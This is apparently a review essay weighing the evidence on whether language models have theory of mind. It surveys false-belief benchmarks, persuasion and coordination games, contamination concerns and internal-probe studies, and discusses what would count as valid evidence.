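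| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 98.8% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 37.9% |

When o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, it answered nearly every false-belief question correctly (first column), but its average did not change. If each wrong answer to a true-belief question came from treating the belief as false, then at high effort o3-mini attributed a false belief in 99.5% of the stories that called for one and 71.5% of those that didn't, compared with 62.5% and 34.5% at low effort. The gap is 28 points both times, so by this simple measure extra reasoning made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs but no better at telling when there was one. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction when told to reason step by step, although its average also improved.

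This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning makes models more robust. De Haan and colleagues point out that o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% as its reasoning effort increased. Still, 49% is far below the 80.5% that GPT-4o scored without reasoning. Newer models may have less of this bias, since GPT-5 and Claude mostly did well on the new stories in which a character had a correct belief despite a misleading label. But de Haan and colleagues don't report these models' scores on ordinary true-belief versions of the Sally-Anne stories, which would have tested this directly.

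Scoring accounts for part of the contrast between BigToM and FANToM. FANToM has about 17 questions per conversation, so a model that got each one right 94% of the time, independently, would get everything right in about 35% of conversations, which is close to o1's result. Scoring can't explain the whole contrast, because by the same arithmetic o3-mini's 97.2% on BigToM would translate into about 62% on FANToM, and it scored 1.9%. Kim and colleagues had also removed BigToM stories on which people disagreed, leaving 249 of the 600 they sampled. This was sensible, since many of the stories had errors, but it probably also removed some of the harder ones.

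Kim and colleagues mainly tested thought-tracing, a method in which a model works out what a character perceived at each step, proposes several guesses about the character's thoughts, and favors the guesses that best explain what the character does next. It raised GPT-4o's average on ParaphrasedToMi from 59.5% to 76%. When they removed the perception step, GPT-4o lost 16 points, and two other models lost 13 and 20. The models apparently tended not to work out who had seen what unless prompted to, which resembles GPT-4's trouble in 2023 with the link between looking and knowing.

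### Forty-six kinds of task

The broadest of these tests, *CogToM*, shows the same weakness. In January 2026, Tong, Yue and colleagues gave 22 models 8,513 multiple-choice questions adapted from 46 kinds of psychology task. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80%. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Trott and colleagues also tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what characters know.

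Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, with most scores between 80% and 95%. They did worst on perception, with a median of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. One perception task uses an object with different pictures on different sides and asks what someone on another side sees. The other asks how an arrangement of objects looks from someone else's position. The below-chance score suggests that models often chose one particular wrong answer, perhaps the view they had just read about.

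These may not be failures of theory of mind. Working out what someone believes often starts with working out what they see, but mentally rotating an arrangement of objects is also a spatial problem, and a model could fail at it while understanding that the other person has a different view. The See-Know task is more informative because it asks what characters know and do given what they have perceived. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children usually master later.

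Some of the other low scores may be due to problems with the questions. In one task on second-order false beliefs, two trained annotators independently chose the same answer only 72% of the time, although an expert then revised or discarded the disputed items. GPT-5.1 helped write the questions for most of the tasks and wrote the first draft of the answers, which could have raised its own score.

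Tong and colleagues told every model to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably lowered GPT-5.1's score on the See-Know task. Claude's results suggest that reasoning matters most on questions where the familiar answer is wrong, so GPT-5.1 might do considerably better if it could work through who saw what before answering.

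## What would count as good evidence of theory of mind?

Kosinski argued in 2023 that if a model answered every one of these questions correctly, there would be two possible conclusions. Either the tests measure theory of mind and the model has it, or the model lacks it and psychologists need to rethink the tests they have long given to children. Ullman reads Kosinski as drawing the first conclusion.

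Ullman argues that a test of theory of mind can be valid for children but not for machines, because what we know about the process behind an answer affects what the answer shows. We can ignore a recording that says "have a nice day" when a sensor triggers it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing. Children need orders of magnitude less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that children and models work differently inside.

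How strongly a pass supports theory of mind depends on the probability of passing with the ability divided by the probability of passing without it. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone with theory of mind passes 95% of the time. If children without it pass 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a child's pass is strong evidence. If a model without it would pass 80% of the time because it has learned from many similar stories, the ratio is about 1.2, and the model's pass is almost no evidence.

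Nobody knows the real figure for models, though, and Ullman's argument doesn't supply it. A skeptic who always assumed it was high could dismiss any performance. We also know much less about the process than the argument ideally requires. Developers know how they trained a model, but Ullman himself compares models to "opaque containers".

Kosinski comes closest to replying in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, with a thought experiment, aimed at Searle, about tiny rooms that work like neurons. He imagines adding rooms to a network until it replicates a whole brain. The network might solve false-belief tasks when it has only a few million rooms. Aging brains lose many neurons but keep most of their abilities, so it would be strange if theory of mind appeared only when the last room was added.

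Ullman can accept all of this. He thinks silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, and his doubts are about what current models have learned. The replica has theory of mind because it copies the brain's inner workings, but the half-built network may share only some of the brain's output. Kosinski also leaves open whether theory of mind arrives before, alongside or after the ability to solve the tasks, and if it could arrive after, solving them isn't enough to show that a model has it.

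### Matching behavior or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model, given someone's action, attributes the same mental state to them as people do, and others ask whether it does so by the same computation. Most of the positive evidence is about behavior and most of the negative evidence is about computation, so both sides could be right.

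They compare this to the mirror test, in which a child or animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

Hu and colleagues think that evaluations should focus on computation, but psychologists don't agree on what people compute. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and use it to infer beliefs and desires from actions, or they may imagine what they would do themselves, or respond more directly to visible cues. Requiring a model to perform the same computation as people also goes further than Ward's condition, which requires states about others' mental states but doesn't require those states to be like a human's. A model might keep track of who believes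 what by a method that no human uses. For Ward's purposes, it seems more useful to ask whether a model tracks beliefs at all.

Test items also demand other skills, which causes more disagreement. In one story that Hu and colleagues discuss, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and she then reads it. The word "confusingly" suggests that someone will be confused, so a model that is good at taking hints might wrongly answer that she expects video. Psychologists often act out these stories for children with puppets, which avoids the problem because the children don't have to wonder why a narrator mentioned something. Hu and colleagues recommend listing the extra skills each item requires, adding controls for them, and giving the same items to people.

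### Two criteria for a valid task

Psychologists had similar worries about their own tests. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, concluded that most classic tests do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be able to explain success. According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, however, they considered false-belief tasks adequate.

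The story of Jill, who leaves her toy in a drawer and doesn't see someone move it to a cupboard, meets the first criterion because Jill thinks the toy is in the drawer and the test-taker knows it isn't. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that many tests for language models blur this distinction, because the model reads the entire conversation and so knows everything anyone in it knows.

The story probably meets the second criterion for a young child, but perhaps not for a model, which may simply have learned to name the first container.

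The obvious remedy is to add a true-belief control, in which Jill watches the move. The first-container rule gives the wrong answer here, but the control violates the first criterion because Jill's belief is the same as the test-taker's. Neither story is good evidence on its own. A model that gets both right must at least be sensitive to whether Jill saw the move, though it may have learned only a rule about who was in the room.

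### When the test becomes training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Kosinski had a reasonable defense against the simplest form, because a research assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021 and the models he tested were trained on data from before September 2021. He also argued that some exposure to similar stories is inevitable and even central to his theory, since children too seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories and conversation.

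Ullman worries that once researchers release a benchmark, or a program that generates test items, developers can train on as many examples as they like. A model might then see so many stories that every new one closely resembles one it has seen. Its score would rise, but we couldn't tell from the score what the model had learned. Ullman gave this as a reason for not offering a systematic set of variations, and apologized in a footnote for the eight he did publish. Those eight had been public since 2023 when de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles for their 2026 study.

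Hu and colleagues call a related problem "training away". If the developer of Ullman's memorizing multiplication machine added the correct answer each time it failed, the machine would make fewer and fewer mistakes but never learn to multiply. Companies can similarly update closed models using the items that researchers showed they failed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that stay fixed, though this excludes most of the strongest models, which are closed.

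### Acting on what others believe

Tests in which a model has to act are harder to pass by recalling the end of a story. In *Position*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth one point, and random play would score exactly one point per round less than the best possible player. Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the partner's moves, enough to win almost every round, but scored 0.97 points per round less than the best possible player. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1 fell only 0.07 points short, though it predicted just 64% of the moves.

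A correct prediction of what someone will do therefore doesn't show that the model will use it. But a partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking, and a program that only counted past moves predicted them just as well. This isn't a problem for Riemer and colleagues, who care about adapting to others by whatever means. It is a problem for Ward's condition, and four newer tests involve players or characters whose beliefs make a difference.

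*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on MindGames, a task in which they try to persuade another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The other player lacks four facts about the proposals. The persuader has to reveal two of them and withhold the other two, because revealing all four leads to a different choice. The other player is a program that chooses rationally and reports its information and preferences only when asked.

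In a persuasion game where the persuader could see what the other player knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of its games as persuader, and people won 22% of theirs. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, significantly more than o1-preview, which did not clearly beat the 10% that the researchers counted as chance. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the other player knew and wanted, while no model did so in more than 23%.

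Story questions can't reveal this weakness, because the story includes everything the model needs to know. But a single instruction to question the other player first might fix it. Once the other player has answered, the hard version of the game becomes the easy one, which o1-preview was already good at, so a later model that does well at the hard version may only have learned to ask questions.

**Producing beliefs.** In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task by having the model produce a specified belief in a character. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally wrong about where an object is, it might let her see the object, send her away and then move it. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or require one character to have a belief about another's belief.

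GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, all of whom had passed two easy tasks to qualify. Its results varied more than the participants' did across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, even though only the names, places and objects differed. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times higher with the questions, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. So a question-answering score can badly overstate what one model can do and be about right for another.

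However, the characters are very simple and only watch what happens. An ordinary planning program that kept a list of what each character had seen could probably solve these tasks too.

**Coordination.** *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two models each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. One word fits the first player's profession, another fits the second's, a third loosely fits both, and the fourth is a common word that fits neither. The best choice, or Schelling point, depends on who knows what, and the instructions give both players this information.

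| Who knows the other's profession | Best choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most of the other 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | The word that loosely fits both | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| Only the first player | The second player's word | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither player | The unrelated word | Struggled unless told to consider the other's knowledge | 10–30% with that advice, almost none without it |

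Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word about 6% of the time, so most models did better than chance in the second row, but not at all reliably. The first player's usual mistake there was to ignore what the second didn't know. No single habit works in all three rows, so this game is harder to pass with a shortcut than the other tests. But there were only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have given it an advantage in seeing which word was supposed to fit whom.

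In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), the model plays hide-and-seek against programs that calculate how likely it is to make each move, so the opponents' beliefs are known exactly. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ.

The researchers showed GPT-5.4 records of earlier rounds and asked it to choose an action. It picked the best one in 66.7% of 54 decisions, and in 96.3% when they told it what the opponent believed. In a separate set of games, it had to estimate the opponent's belief itself, and its typical error was about 16 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have given an error of about 11 points, though that is hard to beat because these opponents were rarely confident about anything. Still, GPT-5.4, like o1-preview in MindGames, used another player's beliefs well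 when it had them but was poor at finding them out.

Xie and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on past games. It then played better in both roles against an opponent from its training. But its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still worse than always answering 50%, so winning more often was not a sign that it had learned to track beliefs.

### Evidence from inside the model

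Researchers can also look for beliefs in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Many heads mainly carried the view of someone who knows everything in the story. A smaller group carried both that view and the character's. A model would need both to distinguish Jill's belief from reality.

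But a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which is not specifically about other people's beliefs, found that a model's internal activity predicted fairly well how committed it was to an action. Yet when the researchers pushed that activity towards a particular action, the model took the action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push. Skipping an entire component changed the action in up to 29% of cases, but this only shows that damaging the model can change its answers. The researchers had no intervention known to work on this model, so the targeted push may have failed because of the method.

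In a convincing experiment, researchers would therefore change one belief and correctly predict the new answer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes close. It found separate representations for each of several interacting agents inside a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers replaced one representation with one from a different sequence of events and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how beliefs relate to what comes next rather than memorizing cases. However, the agents seem to have been artificial processes, and a "belief" here is a set of probabilities, which is very different from Jill's belief about her toy.

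The results for ordinary language models are less clear. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the internal activity of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. BigToM questions normally offer two answers. If these did, the steered model still did worse than random guessing, and the steering may have weakened a bias towards wrong answers rather than improved the model's grasp of beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model until its internal activity yields the correct mental states. Because the method changes the model, it provides poor evidence of what the model could do before, though it may be a good way to improve one.

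For Jill's story, the ideal experiment would change only the part of the model's activity that seems to represent where she thinks the toy is, switching it from the drawer to the cupboard. The model should then predict that she will look in the cupboard and won't be surprised by what she finds, but its answer about where the toy really is should stay the same. If that answer changed too, the researchers would have altered the model's record of the toy's location rather than of Jill's belief.

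### Which evidence matters depends on what a belief is

Ward relies on the intentional stance but mentions two other accounts of belief. On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act and speak accordingly in a wide range of situations. The best evidence is then robust behavior, including in tests that require action, regardless of what happens inside the model. Even the dense coverage of possible stories that worries Ullman would be enough if it never failed. GPT-5's uneven results across hospitals and weddings count directly against its having theory of mind on this account.

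On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for something and guides behavior. Ullman's emphasis on the process behind an answer fits this account best. Under this account, behavior is only indirect evidence of belief, and experiments that change internal states matter most.

Under the intentional stance, the test is whether describing a model as having beliefs about beliefs predicts its behavior better than a simpler description does. Existing scores are sometimes enough to run this test. On the reworded Sally-Anne stories, the description "it works out what the character believes" predicts 64% of the answers from o3-mini at high effort. The simpler description "it assumes that the character is wrong" predicts about 86%, if the model's errors on true beliefs all came from treating them as false.
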